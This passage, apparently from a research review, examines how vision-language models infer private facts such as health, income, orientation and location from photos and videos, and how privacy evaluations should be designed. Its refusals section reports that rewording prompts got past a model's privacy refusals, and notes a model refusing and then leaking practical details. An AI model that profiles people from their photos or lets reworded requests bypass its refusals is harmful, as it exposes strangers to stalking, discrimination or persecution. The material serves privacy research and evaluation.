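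When asked which of two versions earned more, the models tended to choose the man and frequently ranked Black women below everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the same group almost every time in 79% of the pairings between groups, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. When estimating one person's salary band, the models again placed men above women and mostly placed white people highest. Their guesses about education were less consistent. GPT-5 rated women as slightly better educated in single photos, while Alibaba's Qwen rated men higher.

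One limit of the design is that the models had to choose between two people on no real evidence, which users seldom ask for so directly. Another is that editing a face may also make it look older or less cheerful, though the researchers checked for such side effects and found that their main results held up. They also discarded about 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

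An accuracy score can't detect this problem and may even reward it. Men earn more than women on average, so a model that lowers its salary estimate for every woman could be right more often than one that ignores sex, without having learned anything about the particular woman in the photo. An evaluator could test the role of objects the same way, by editing the insulin pen out of the kitchen and asking again. If the model still suggests diabetes, it wasn't relying on the pen.

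### When the label is wrong

A confident wrong guess can do as much harm as a correct one. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex relations and that six can punish them with death. In those countries, a straight man whom a model labels as gay is in the same danger as a gay man until he can prove the label wrong, which seems hard to do.

Milder errors can also do harm. A landlord might run an applicant's photos through a model, which returns "likely a heavy drinker" because of a shelf of bottles that came with her current flat. If the landlord rejects her without giving a reason, she has no chance to explain. A person spreading gossip could do the same harm, but a model's answer may include a detailed list of clues, which makes a weak guess look well researched.

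Some tests can't show how often models label people wrongly. To test a way of altering photos so that models decline to answer, Fan and colleagues built a set of 522 public photos with questions about private attributes, and measured how often three older open models gave an answer. On unaltered photos, the models answered 77% to 94% of the questions. The answer rate suits the study's purpose, but we don't know how many answers were right because the researchers avoided collecting facts about the photos' owners.

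### What EU law says about a guess

Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age and income are ordinary personal data, which organisations may process more freely.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 9 covers facts that can be inferred from data as well as those stated in the data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, an official had to declare his partner's name for publication on an anti-corruption website. The Court treated the name as data about sexual orientation because readers could infer the official's orientation from it. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. In a 2023 case about Meta,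 it said that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Article 9 could therefore cover a guess that Nadia has an anxiety disorder even if the guess is wrong.

If data counted as special-category whenever it allowed a sensitive inference, almost any wedding photo would qualify, since it suggests the couple's orientation. The European Data Protection Board took a more workable approach in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. Footage of a church doesn't fall under Article 9 of the GDPR merely because worshippers appear in it, but it does when somebody processes it to deduce their religion. By that reasoning, Article 9 wouldn't apply to a company merely because it stores holiday photos, but it would apply to one that uses a VLM to identify which of the holidaymakers are Muslim. Public posting may not exempt the company, because the exception for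 public data requires that the person clearly chose to publish the sensitive fact itself.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower ban on biometric categorisation, in force since February 2025. It covers AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that analyses the faces in people's social media photos to guess their politics and send them targeted messages. The list doesn't include health. The ban also doesn't cover a model that infers someone's religion from a crucifix on the wall, because a crucifix isn't biometric data. The GDPR would still apply to a company that did this.

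Neither law does much about a neighbour who privately asks a chatbot whether Nadia is ill. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and the AI Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional use. The company that runs the chatbot has no such exemption, so in practice the laws affect the neighbour mostly through what they require of that company.

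## How much more do models infer from many photos or a video?

A neighbour who wonders whether Nadia is ill can usually look at more than one photo, because her account may hold several hundred. Tömekçe and colleagues tested models on one photo at a time, so their results don't cover what a model could infer only by combining several photos.

Weak clues add up because each one builds on the odds set by the previous ones. Suppose 10% of people in Nadia's town work nights, and a photo is twice as likely to show breakfast at sunset if its owner works nights. One such photo raises the probability that Nadia works nights from 10% to 18%, and five raise it to 78%. This holds only if the photos are independent, so five taken during one week of jet lag should count as a single clue.

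Repeated photos also help distinguish lasting circumstances from temporary ones. A wheelchair in the hallway in one photo might belong to a visitor, but if it is there at Christmas, in March and in August, somebody in the household probably uses it. Different photos can also be combined to infer something that none of them shows alone. A view from Nadia's balcony may reveal which building she lives in, and a dated festival wristband may reveal that she is away until Sunday. Someone who sees both can infer that her flat is empty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "aggregated mosaic information" in *Profiling for Pennies*, meaning information that exists in no single source.

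More photos don't always make a model's inferences more accurate. People photograph weddings and holidays more than ordinary days, so an album is a biased sample of a person's life. A model that treats restaurant photos as evidence of wealth will be more confident after seeing a hundred of them than after one, but its inference may be just as wrong.

### Ten photos each from 251 volunteers

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPI, a dataset for testing inference from sets of photos. The researchers recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photos and reported 12 facts about themselves, including age, income, health and personality type. Self-reporting avoids having annotators guess strangers' salaries. But the researchers asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected the 12 attributes, so the albums probably reveal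 more than ten random photos would. Some volunteers also swapped their own photos for similar public ones.

The researchers then built HolmesEye, in which a VLM describes each photo and compares photos in small groups. A language model summarises the results, prompts the VLM to re-examine photos when information is missing, and produces a final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7% with a single well-designed prompt and 90.5% as part of HolmesEye. Liu and colleagues report the gain over earlier methods as 10.8%, but it is 10.8 percentage points, a relative rise of 13.6%. Both methods had all ten photos, so the gain comes from examining them in a better way.

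In a trial on 50 volunteers, comparing three photos at a time worked better than comparing two, five or seven. Larger groups contain more connections, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse at finding them. Current models may well handle more photos at once.

The 90.5% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of facts that the system got right. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on seven attributes with a scale, such as income and health. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how close each guess was, including its own guesses. Partial credit can produce a high score even without the photos. If a scale has five steps, credit falls evenly from full marks to nothing, and the volunteers are spread evenly over the steps, always picking the middle step earns 70% on average. The study has no control baseline, so we can't tell how much of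 the 90.5% comes from the photos.

Fifty people with higher education did the same task, with search engines allowed. They averaged 75.5% and took 11 minutes 29 seconds per volunteer, compared with 90.5% and 3 minutes 23 seconds for HolmesEye with Claude. The people and the system may have been tested on different albums, because the people saw albums from only 50 volunteers, while the system's scores are identical to its averages over all 251. The people did about as well as GPT-4o with a single prompt (75.9%).

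Liu and colleagues also say that HolmesEye beat people by 15.0% on abstract attributes, but 15.0 points is the gap across all 12 attributes. The gap was 18.1 points on psychological traits and 8.3 points on age, sex and region.

### Is there a right answer about someone's personality?

HolmesEye scored lowest on personality type, at 70.2%. The volunteers gave their type under the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or letters. Psychologists have long criticised it, partly because many people get a different type when they retake it. A randomly chosen type matches two of the four letters on average, so if the judge gave a quarter of the marks for each letter, random guessing would score 50% and HolmesEye's gain over that baseline would be about 0.40.

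The highest score was for leadership tendency, at 96.8%, above age (96.1%) and sex (91.4%). It is hard to believe that ten photos reveal leadership tendency more reliably than sex. Partial credit may explain some of this. The ground truth was also just the volunteers' opinion of themselves, which a model might predict fairly well from their jobs. These self-ratings may not be comparable between people, since a shy manager and a bossy student could give themselves the same rating.

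An evaluator who wants to keep such traits could ask volunteers the same questions a month later. If the volunteers' two sets of answers agree only 75% of the time, a model that matches the first set 90% of the time has probably benefited from generous scoring. It makes sense to report these results as agreement with a self-description and leave them out of the overall average. They still matter for privacy, because even a meaningless label can harm the person it is applied to.

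HolmesEye's errors were also systematic. Claude and GPT-4o too often placed people in higher socioeconomic categories, as we might expect if volunteers photographed their better days.

### Does a video reveal more than a still?

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already posted on social media. Half of the videos were shorter than 26 seconds. They asked several VLMs to infer seven facts about each poster from the images alone, without sound, and allowed the models to answer "unknown". Sixty people each did the same for ten videos.

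The best model score on every attribute was far above the human score, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are superhuman at this task. But the highest scores often came from models that hardly ever answered. GPT-4o mini gave an answer about occupation in only 3.5% of cases, and 76.9% of those answers were right. People abstained only on location, about a third of the time.

The table shows results for Qwen-VL-Max, the Alibaba model that the researchers used for most of their analysis. The two columns for all videos count abstentions as misses.

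| Attribute | People, all videos | Model, when it answered | Model, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 67% | 79% | 59% |
| Age | 56% | 50% | 40% |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% | 24% |
| Education | 38% | 36% | 25% |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Income | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Location | 21% | 37% | 28% |

Over all the videos, the model identified fewer facts than people did, except for location. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because it skipped some videos, while people who guess every time are sometimes right by luck. A smaller Alibaba model that abstained less did slightly better than people on education, income and occupation. A fair comparison would score people and the model on only the videos that the model answered. The human scores are also easy to beat. About 52% of the correct answers on marital status were "single", so always answering "single" would have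 beaten the human raters on that question.

To find out whether movement matters, Zhang and colleagues also tested shuffled videos and single frames. Shuffling the frames lowered one model's accuracy on marital status by 10.9 points, and the researchers infer that the model relies on how people interact over time. But in the main test this model answered the marital status question for only about one video in ten, so the drop may amount to five or six videos.

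Averaged over all seven attributes, the full video beat a single frame by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Fifteen stills from the same video beat a single frame by 4.9 points. Seeing several moments therefore helped a little, but there is no good evidence that movement added anything. The gain from extra frames is probably small because a half-minute clip mostly shows one place at one time, whereas PAPI's volunteers could choose photos from ten different occasions.

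The content of a video made much more difference. The model got the poster's age right for 80% of fashion videos but only 23% of pet videos and 22% of travel videos. Average accuracy rose from 12% when a person was visible for less than a fifth of the video to 39% when someone was visible for nearly all of it. The model also inferred more from close-ups than from long shots.

Accuracy was lower, however, for videos with more kinds of object. It averaged 42% for those with at most two kinds and 29% for those with three to five. Some objects misled the model. It cited phones as strong evidence of where people lived, but its accuracy on location rose by 8.6 points when the researchers obscured the phones. Extra photos can therefore lower accuracy if they contain misleading objects such as phones.

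Wearable cameras seldom film the person who wears them. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on first-person footage from more than 800 people and found that they could recover facts such as the wearer's sex and race with 70–80% accuracy. The best-informed of the study's four attackers also knows that two clips have the same wearer, but not who the wearer is. Anyone looking at an ordinary social media account has the same knowledge, because one person usually posted everything on it.

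### Chains that may join two strangers

Photos scattered across the web may not all show the same person or object. In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) asked six open VLMs questions about pictures of celebrities, cars and tattoos. A language model then combined the answers into stories about a particular person or car, called privacy chains. One chain places a silver Bentley on grass near a group of people under an umbrella, and also beside the ocean. Another describes a koi fish tattoo on somebody's back or arm and includes speculation about the owner's cultural background.

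The uncertainty about the tattoo suggests that the chain may combine two people who both like koi, and there may also be two Bentleys. When a model merges strangers, more photos make the result worse, because each one adds detail to a person who doesn't exist. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the photos in a chain relate to the same person before scoring its conclusions.

Liu, Le and Carlsson show their chains only as examples. Their percentages, which range from about 2% for one model to 50% for another, measure how often a single answer contained something they counted as a leak, such as a celebrity's name. These figures help compare models, but they don't measure how much the combination adds. The celebrity results may also reflect what the models remember about famous people.

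Sun and colleagues tested chains of inference about the invented people in MultiPriv and scored each model by the average share of steps it completed. The model with the best overall score averaged 88% of steps in English and 73% in Chinese. If each step has an 88% chance of success and mistakes are independent, a model completes all of a four-step chain only about 60% of the time.

### Grading a combination of clues

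If clues are more serious together than apart, an evaluator needs a way to grade the combination. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts visual clues into four levels. Level 1 clues, such as a recognisable face or a passport number, identify somebody outright. Level 2 clues, such as a full name or a medical condition, become harmful once somebody links them to a person. Level 3 covers age, occupation and location cues, which mostly matter in combination. Level 4 is generally harmless context, such as the interior of a home.

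Each kind of clue in an image earns 330, 30, 5 or 1 points depending on its level, and a formula converts the total into a severity score between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the weights so that one clue from a higher level outweighs any number of clues from lower levels. For example, an image that reveals someone's age, sex, occupation and hobby earns 20 points, while one that reveals only a name earns 30.

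This rule gives a consistent ranking, but it poorly reflects how combined facts narrow a population. In the town of 200,000 people, four facts of that kind gave a person a 51% chance of being unique, whereas a common name might fit dozens of residents. The framework also grades one image at a time. Even if an evaluator pooled a whole account, a wheelchair would count the same in one photo as in thirty, because the score counts kinds of clue.

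Tsaprazlis and colleagues then tested on 6,736 images whether models could judge severity themselves. Without guidance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rated images on average 0.20 and 0.17 below the framework's score. They underrated images whose risk came from a combination of modest clues, often treating them as nearly harmless. With the full framework in their instructions, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.05 below the framework's score and Gemini 0.01 above it.

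A chatbot that underrates combinations would give poor advice to someone deciding whether a photo is safe to post. But the test measures agreement with a formula, which the researchers didn't check against how many people an intruder could actually find. Gemini 3 Flash had also helped label the images it was tested on.

### Plotting gain against the number of photos

The most direct evidence on how the number of photos affects inference comes from a side experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied that number. They gave each model a single prompt, without using HolmesEye.

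| Photos per person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| 9 | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| 11 | 80.1% | 76.2% |

Accuracy rises steeply as photos are added and then levels off, which Liu and colleagues take as support for using ten photos. The levelling off may partly result from the study's design. The ten-photo scores are identical to the averages for all 251 volunteers, although the experiment used photos from only 50, so the scores being compared may not describe the same people. The steep rise is also hard to interpret. If a volunteer chose one photo to reflect her health, leaving it out removes the only evidence on that question, whereas in an ordinary account the evidence would be less neatly confined to one photo.

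A better test would use photos that people had posted for their own reasons, perhaps 50 from each person. The evaluator would draw 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 photos and ask the same questions each time, repeating the smaller draws so that one unusually revealing photo doesn't skew the result. The draws should be random because consecutive photos often show the same event.

The control extends the shuffled-photo test by giving the model the same number of photos, each from a different person. Accuracy on this control can improve as the number of photos grows. Twenty photos from twenty volunteers might show that most test subjects are students in their twenties, which would help a model guess about any of them.

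Suppose accuracy rises from 40% with one of Nadia's photos to 70% with 20, while accuracy with the mixed photos rises from 30% to 50%. The gain over the control, as a share of the largest possible gain, then grows from 0.14 to 0.40. If the evaluator had kept the one-photo control of 30% throughout, the final gain would have been 0.57. If mixed photos confuse the model, for instance by showing it 20 different faces, always giving the most common answer is a better baseline.

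Plotting the gain against the number of photos reveals differences between models that score the same on a ten-photo test. One model may reach nearly its full gain with two photos, which puts even people who rarely post at risk. Another may improve steadily with each photo and mainly threaten people with long posting histories. The curve also shows whether deleting old photos would help. If the gain levels off after five photos, deleting half of a 200-photo album gives almost no protection. A flat curve can also mean that the model handles many images poorly, so the evaluator should try giving it the photos in small groups before concluding that the rest of the album adds no information.

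The curve can also help show whether a model combines clues across photos or just has more chances to place one correctly. The best models place about one outdoor photo in five within a kilometre. If every photo had that chance independently, at least one would be placed correctly for 67% of people with five photos and 89% of people with ten. The true figures are probably lower, because some people mostly take photos with few clues to their location, and a model will fail on most of those.

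To measure how much a model gains from seeing a person's photos together, an evaluator can also run it on each photo separately and count the people for whom at least one answer was right. This count overstates what a user could learn from the separate photos, because the user wouldn't know which answer to trust. If the model is right about even more people when it sees all their photos together, it must be combining clues that were too weak to use alone.

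## How can evaluators know the right answers without exposing real people?

To score a model's guess that Nadia has an anxiety disorder, an evaluator has to know whether she has one. Nadia has written about her panic attacks only on an anonymous account, so the evaluator would have to identify her and then look into her health, which is the intrusion the test is meant to measure. Testing people who don't mind sharing this information avoids the problem, but they probably leave more clues than Nadia does. Lermen and colleagues had the same difficulty with pseudonymous accounts, because the accounts worth testing are anonymous and the right answers are therefore hard to collect.

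### Six substitutes for Nadia

Researchers have found six ways to get answers without investigating someone like her.

| Source of the answers | Realism | Reliability of the answers | Consent | What evaluators can safely release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers label strangers' public posts | High | Good for sex, poor for income | None | Totals |
| Volunteers report their own details | Medium | Good for age, poor for personality | Yes, but not from others in their photos | Whatever the volunteers agreed to |
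| Researchers stage scenes | Medium | Excellent for location | Yes, but perhaps not from residents | Most of it |
| Researchers invent people | Low | Exact | Not needed | Everything |
| Researchers remove the link between an account and a real name | Fairly high | Excellent | None | Totals |
| Researchers split one person's history in two | Fairly low | Excellent | None | Totals |

Strangers' posts are the most realistic material because nobody made them for a test. Tömekçe and colleagues used Reddit photos and kept only the facts that a person could infer, which biases a model's score upward. Mistakes in the labels can bias it downward.

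Volunteers can give evaluators the right answers because they know their own age and income. But Liu and colleagues asked their volunteers to pick photos that hinted at these facts, which makes the test easier than real life. The researchers also checked the photos against the reported facts and discussed any inconsistencies with the volunteers. This catches careless answers, but it may also remove photos that would have led a model to a wrong answer, such as a student's picture of a borrowed sports car.

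The people who volunteer may also be unrepresentative. Participants in Sony AI's FHIBE, a collection of photos for testing whether computer vision treats groups of people fairly, could answer "Prefer not to say" about disability and pregnancy, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*. Participants should have that choice, but in a privacy test, people who hide an illness would be the most likely to use it, and the evaluator would be left with people who are open about theirs.

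Luo and colleagues knew exactly where their photos were taken because they took them themselves. They staged scenes to include house numbers, licence plates and other identifying features, which probably makes the photos easier to locate than ordinary ones. Staging works much less well for personal attributes. A researcher posing as a pensioner will photograph what they imagine a pensioner's kitchen looks like, and a model that has learned the same stereotype will answer correctly.

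Invented people have the same weakness. An image generator asked to draw a nurse's flat may well put a stethoscope on the table. Sun and colleagues avoided some of this by writing fixed profiles for their 40 synthetic people, but they also connected the images through explicit identifiers such as faces and names, which makes linking easier than usual. Tömekçe and colleagues see well-made synthetic data as a promising way to address the shortage of test material, while Lermen and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to make it realistic enough for identification. Both may be right, because an evaluator can test attribute inference on one invented photo, but naming a person involves searching among many other people, and an invented person has no staff page or race results for a search tool to find.

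Removing the link from a real account, as Lermen and colleagues did on Hacker News, gives more realistic material. But those users weren't hiding, and their edited profiles still included the names of people they knew, so the share of them that the system identified is probably too high. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other profiles, because a well-calibrated system would not make more mistakes on them. That seems optimistic, because a profile with few clues fits more people, and the error rate stays low only if the system detects this and abstains.

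Splitting each Reddit user's history in two lets evaluators know for certain which halves belong together without identifying anyone. In one version, the researchers discarded a year of comments between the halves so that both wouldn't discuss the same news. But the halves are probably still more alike than a person's main account and the one they use for secrets, which also makes the test too easy.

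Splitting a photo album would be worse. Jiang and colleagues studied a tool that locates a street photo by finding the most similar one in a large collection. When the collection included other photos by the same photographer, the tool picked one of those 58% of the time, compared with about 32% if the photographer had made no difference. An evaluator who split Nadia's album could therefore be measuring whether a model recognises her phone's camera. Choosing people who changed phones between the two halves would help, though their habits would still identify some of them.

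Most of these designs make the task easier than it would be with Nadia, so evaluators usually learn more from a model's failure than from its success.

### When the model has seen the test before

Photo collections with coordinates are convenient for evaluators because the answers come with the pictures. But the best-known collections have been online for years, and companies can easily gather them as training data. Models may therefore have trained on the test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) describes three new test sets, built partly because of this risk with the standard ones, Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k.

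Test photos that also appear in a tool's photo library can greatly inflate its measured accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that a library used by several specialised location tools contained 467 of the 4,536 test photos in YFCC4k. A tool that copies the location of the most similar library photo placed 27.3% of the test photos within 1 km. After the researchers removed the duplicates and some randomly chosen photos from the library, it placed 18.9% within 1 km. The drop of 8.4 percentage points is about what we would expect if the tool had located every duplicate correctly.

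Nobody can search a VLM's weights for a photo in this way, so evaluators need indirect probes. Anthropic, for example, tested whether models could locate the Twitter users in its dataset from their pseudonyms alone. The pseudonyms were created for that dataset, so a model that could locate users from them would almost certainly have seen it. The models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, compared with 677 km for always guessing New York City.

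An evaluator could catch a model that remembers the tweets but not the pseudonyms by giving it the first half of a tweet and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. The evaluator could also paraphrase the tweets. If accuracy drops even though the paraphrases keep all the clues, the model was probably relying on memory.

Models with a search tool could also look up the dataset during the test. Anthropic blocked searches that quoted the posts or included the pseudonyms, and its search logs showed no attempts to retrieve the dataset.

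Anthropic ran an extra test on photos taken after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends, and reports a similar distribution of results. This is good evidence against contamination, because newer photos should if anything be harder. Shops close and buildings change, so a model may not recognise a street it learned about two years earlier. But developers sometimes continue to adjust a model after its stated cutoff, so it is safer to use photos taken after the model's release.

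Photos that nobody has published are safer still. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on images that appear in no public dataset (*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*). Bellingcat used its staff's own holiday photos for the same reason, but GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that it had to leave five out of its second round because its article on the first had printed them. An evaluator should also check that the company whose model is under test won't train on uploaded photos.

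*GEO-Detective* acknowledges that its test photos may have been in its model's training data. It argues that the comparison between its agent and the baseline still holds, because both use the same model and contamination would affect them equally. This is a reasonable defence of the difference between the two scores, but not of the scores themselves. Contamination could also make the agent's tools look less useful than they are, because they can't improve on the model's answer if it has already memorised where a photo was taken.

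Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation wouldn't make the danger any smaller, because companies train on many social media sites anyway. That is a fair point about people whose old posts are in the training data. But a model can't have memorised a photo that someone posts tomorrow, so a test contaminated with memorised examples would overstate what the model can infer from that photo.

### Whose photos end up in a test

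Photos of streets and landmarks are easier to collect than photos of living rooms. Earlier location tests favoured well-known places and often used low-resolution images from Google Street View, which Luo and colleagues say understate what models can do with a sharp phone photo. These two faults bias the results in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the risk to someone who posts pictures from home.

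*LocationAgent* (2026) notes that tests of step-by-step location reasoning mostly use street views from developed regions and include little from China. One remedy is to decide in advance how many photos each kind of place should contribute. Wang, Shao and Kim did this for South Korea in *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025). They sorted 161 cities and counties into four groups by population density and economic output, then chose 30 Street View images for each of nine kinds of place in each group, for a total of 1,080.

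The ten models the researchers tested often guessed Seoul for photos taken in other cities. If the researchers had sampled photos in proportion to how many people post them, many more would probably have come from Seoul, and this habit would have raised the models' scores. Each of the four groups has 270 images, so the margin of error on a group's accuracy is at most about six percentage points. Each kind of place has only 30 images per group, so the margin there can reach 18 points, which is too wide for comparing markets with temples. The researchers also found locations by searching for terms such as "traditional market" with a city's name, so the test favours places that turn up in searches over back streets.

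People who post a lot can dominate a test. If ten members of a forum have each posted 100 photos and a thousand others have each posted one, a random sample of photos would take about half its pictures from those ten people. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling people first, and then the same number of photos from each. In the collections that Jiang and colleagues examined, the ten busiest photographers supplied 18% of the test photos in the street-view set OpenStreetView-5M, but only 3% in YFCC4k.

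Researchers often have to exclude people who post very little, because there is nothing to test. Lermen and colleagues kept only Reddit users who were active enough to leave clues, and excluded the most active partly to remove bots. Their figures therefore describe fairly active users, and the risk to someone with three comments is probably much lower.

### When the answer key is wrong

Label errors usually lower a good model's score, but they can also raise it. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong for 10% of people. A perfect model would score 90%. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, would match a correct label for 81% of people and a wrong one for 1%, scoring 82%. But a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labeller would score 100%.

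A labeller and a model looking at the same photo are likely to make some of the same mistakes. An expensive motorcycle may lead both to label its owner as rich. Answers from a payslip or a phone's location sensor don't have this problem, which is the best reason to prefer answers from outside the photo.

When several people label the same photo, a majority vote hides how much they disagreed. Luo and colleagues had four people annotate their photos and settled differences by voting. If the annotators in such a study split three to one on many photos, the categories are less clear than the final labels suggest. When careful labellers can't agree from a photo on a personal attribute such as income, the photo probably doesn't reveal it, so evaluators can use that photo to test whether a model abstains.

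Even measured answers rest on assumptions. Some of the Twitter users Anthropic studied may have tweeted most from an office rather than a home. The researchers also dropped 198 of the 1,895 users in the test set because no place qualified as a home. Those people may move around more than most and be harder to locate.

### People who never agreed to take part

Ethics boards approved or cleared most of these studies, but that doesn't settle every question about consent. Luo and colleagues' work was classed as "Not Human Subjects Research" because they posed for the photos themselves and included no identifiable strangers. Yet they took some pictures from a car in residential neighbourhoods, and their ethics statement doesn't mention the residents.

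Lermen and colleagues avoided testing Hacker News or Reddit accounts whose owners were anonymous. They made an exception for the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews, partly because an earlier researcher had already identified six of them. They published no names, but the earlier identification didn't mean that anyone had permission to identify the scientists again. The experiment is also the closest they came to testing people like Nadia, and they couldn't confirm its results. If Anthropic still knows who the participants are, it could have checked the matches and returned only the totals, as Alphabet did for the test on its search logs. The researchers would then have had reliable figures without learning whether any particular guess was right.

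Volunteers can't consent for everyone in their albums. A family photo may show a sister's children, and a volunteer who reports being married also reveals something about a spouse. *FHIBE* reports that the dataset's makers checked images by hand and removed bystanders and licence plates. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, they painted over these details instead of blurring them, to protect people better while preserving the rest of the scene.

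Editing identifying details out of the background works well for a test of fairness, but a privacy test depends on those details. If the evaluator paints out a licence plate, the model loses a clue that a snoop would have. If software fills the gap with an invented hedge, the model may treat the hedge as evidence. It makes sense to ask people in the background for permission where possible and to drop photos where they refuse, although this removes many pictures of people socialising.

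### Publishing the answers

A dataset that pairs photos with their owners' cities, incomes and illnesses contains private information, and once it is public, companies can train models on it. Lermen and colleagues released neither their data nor their code, because the code would make it trivial to try the same attack on people who really are anonymous. Tömekçe and colleagues released their software but not their photos or labels. They write that only they had access to the dataset, but also that they gave OpenAI and Google access to their data before publishing. Warning developers is good practice, but sharing the data gives strangers' details and the test's answers to the companies whose models are being tested.

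If evaluators keep their data secret, outsiders can't check the labels or test a newer model on the same photos. Using invented people avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues put their benchmark online without exposing anyone, and if models learn its answers, researchers can invent 40 more people. For real photos from existing collections, Jiang and colleagues released only lists of image numbers, which let others repeat their work without creating new copies of the pictures.

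FHIBE's participants can withdraw their images at any time, but this is hard to carry out once other people have downloaded them. Withdrawals also change the test. If twenty people leave, the evaluator has to recalculate an old model's score on those who remain before comparing it with a new model's. Such care is expensive, and Nature Asia reports that FHIBE's creators found the dataset challenging and costly to make.

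A cheaper arrangement is for one organisation to keep the photos and answers, run other people's models on them and publish only totals. Even totals can reveal who someone is when the groups are small. Liu and colleagues recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, about eight per occupation. If an evaluator reported that a model had correctly identified the one nurse with epilepsy, her colleagues might know who it was.

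## What do refusals tell an evaluator?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model where each of 500 photos was taken, and the model declines to answer for half of them. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model was unable to locate those photos or could locate them but treated the question as improper.

An evaluator could be measuring any of three things. Capability is what the model can infer without safeguards. Willingness is what it infers when someone asks plainly. Deployed behaviour is what a product returns after the company has added its own instructions, filters and tools. A curious stranger using a chatbot sees the deployed behaviour, while a persistent intruder gets closer to the model's full capability.

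### The same photos, 20.6% and 76.0%

Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V the same questions about their Reddit photos in three wordings. They counted a response as a refusal only if the model cited safety concerns. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Wording | Refused | Right, all questions | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.5% | 20.6% | 45% |
| Reworded | 1.2% | 76.0% | 77% |
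| Reworded, with advice on reasoning | 0% | 77.6% | 78% |

The 20.6% is a fair estimate of the accuracy someone would have got at the time by asking the obvious question, and the 77.6% is closer to what the model could do. Publishing only the first figure would have reassured people about a model whose accuracy nearly quadrupled when the wording changed.

A refusal rate can understate how much a cautious model holds back. In the plain run, GPT-4V answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and refused 54.5%, so an evaluator who assumed it could have answered every refused question correctly would put its ceiling at 75.1%. It later scored 76.0%, and it can't have known all the answers it withheld, since even at its best it got fewer than half of the income questions right. The plain wording almost certainly made it worse on the questions it did answer too, perhaps because it gave vague replies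 that didn't cite safety.

Refusals can be bypassed in newer models too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports raising the response rates of commercial models to 100% on location questions, although many of those answers would have been wrong. Rewording a question takes no specialist skill, so a test based on the motivated intruder should measure what a model is able to infer.

### When a refusal counts as a mistake

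Some benchmarks, including MultiPriv, mark a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose one model refuses half of the questions and gets 90% of the rest right, while another answers everything and gets 45% right. Both score 45%, but the first is much more dangerous if somebody can get past its refusals. If its developer later relaxes the refusals, its score will jump even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

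Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, because the remaining questions aren't a random sample. GPT-4o, for example, gave locations for only a few DoxBench photos. It makes more sense to report right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and refusals as separate shares of all questions, then repeat the test with refusals reduced as far as possible.

A model that replies "I can't tell where this person lives" could be abstaining or refusing, and it can be hard to tell which. One check is to ask about the clue instead of the conclusion. If the model can name the football team whose logo hangs in the dormitory room, and the state where the team plays, it has enough information to guess. Abstaining may still be right, but the evaluator can rule out that the model failed to recognise the logo.

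Some refusals also give away part of the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model refused an explicit request about drugs and then gave related practical details. Similarly, a model shown a photo could decline to give an address and then point out the street sign and the bus route. Software that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count this as a refusal, so evaluators should grade what the whole response reveals.

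A user can also ask more than once. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one answer in 64% of cases. Attempts are seldom independent, since a model that refuses a question about a photo once will probably refuse it again, but an evaluator can measure how often repeated attempts succeed by asking each question several times.

### Country but not street

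A model can also give part of the answer, such as the country without the street. Ethan Mendes and colleagues studied this kind of control in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024) and trained separate models to moderate disclosure. But each disclosure policy can need its own trained model, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026).

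Chen and colleagues tested four open models on photos from Yang et al.'s study of contextual integrity. People had decided how much location detail suited each photo: nothing more specific than a continent or similar, a country or city, or a precise place. GPT-4o mini then judged how much detail each model's answer contained. These are the results for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, unaided and with four kinds of help.

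| Help given to the model | Right level of detail | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
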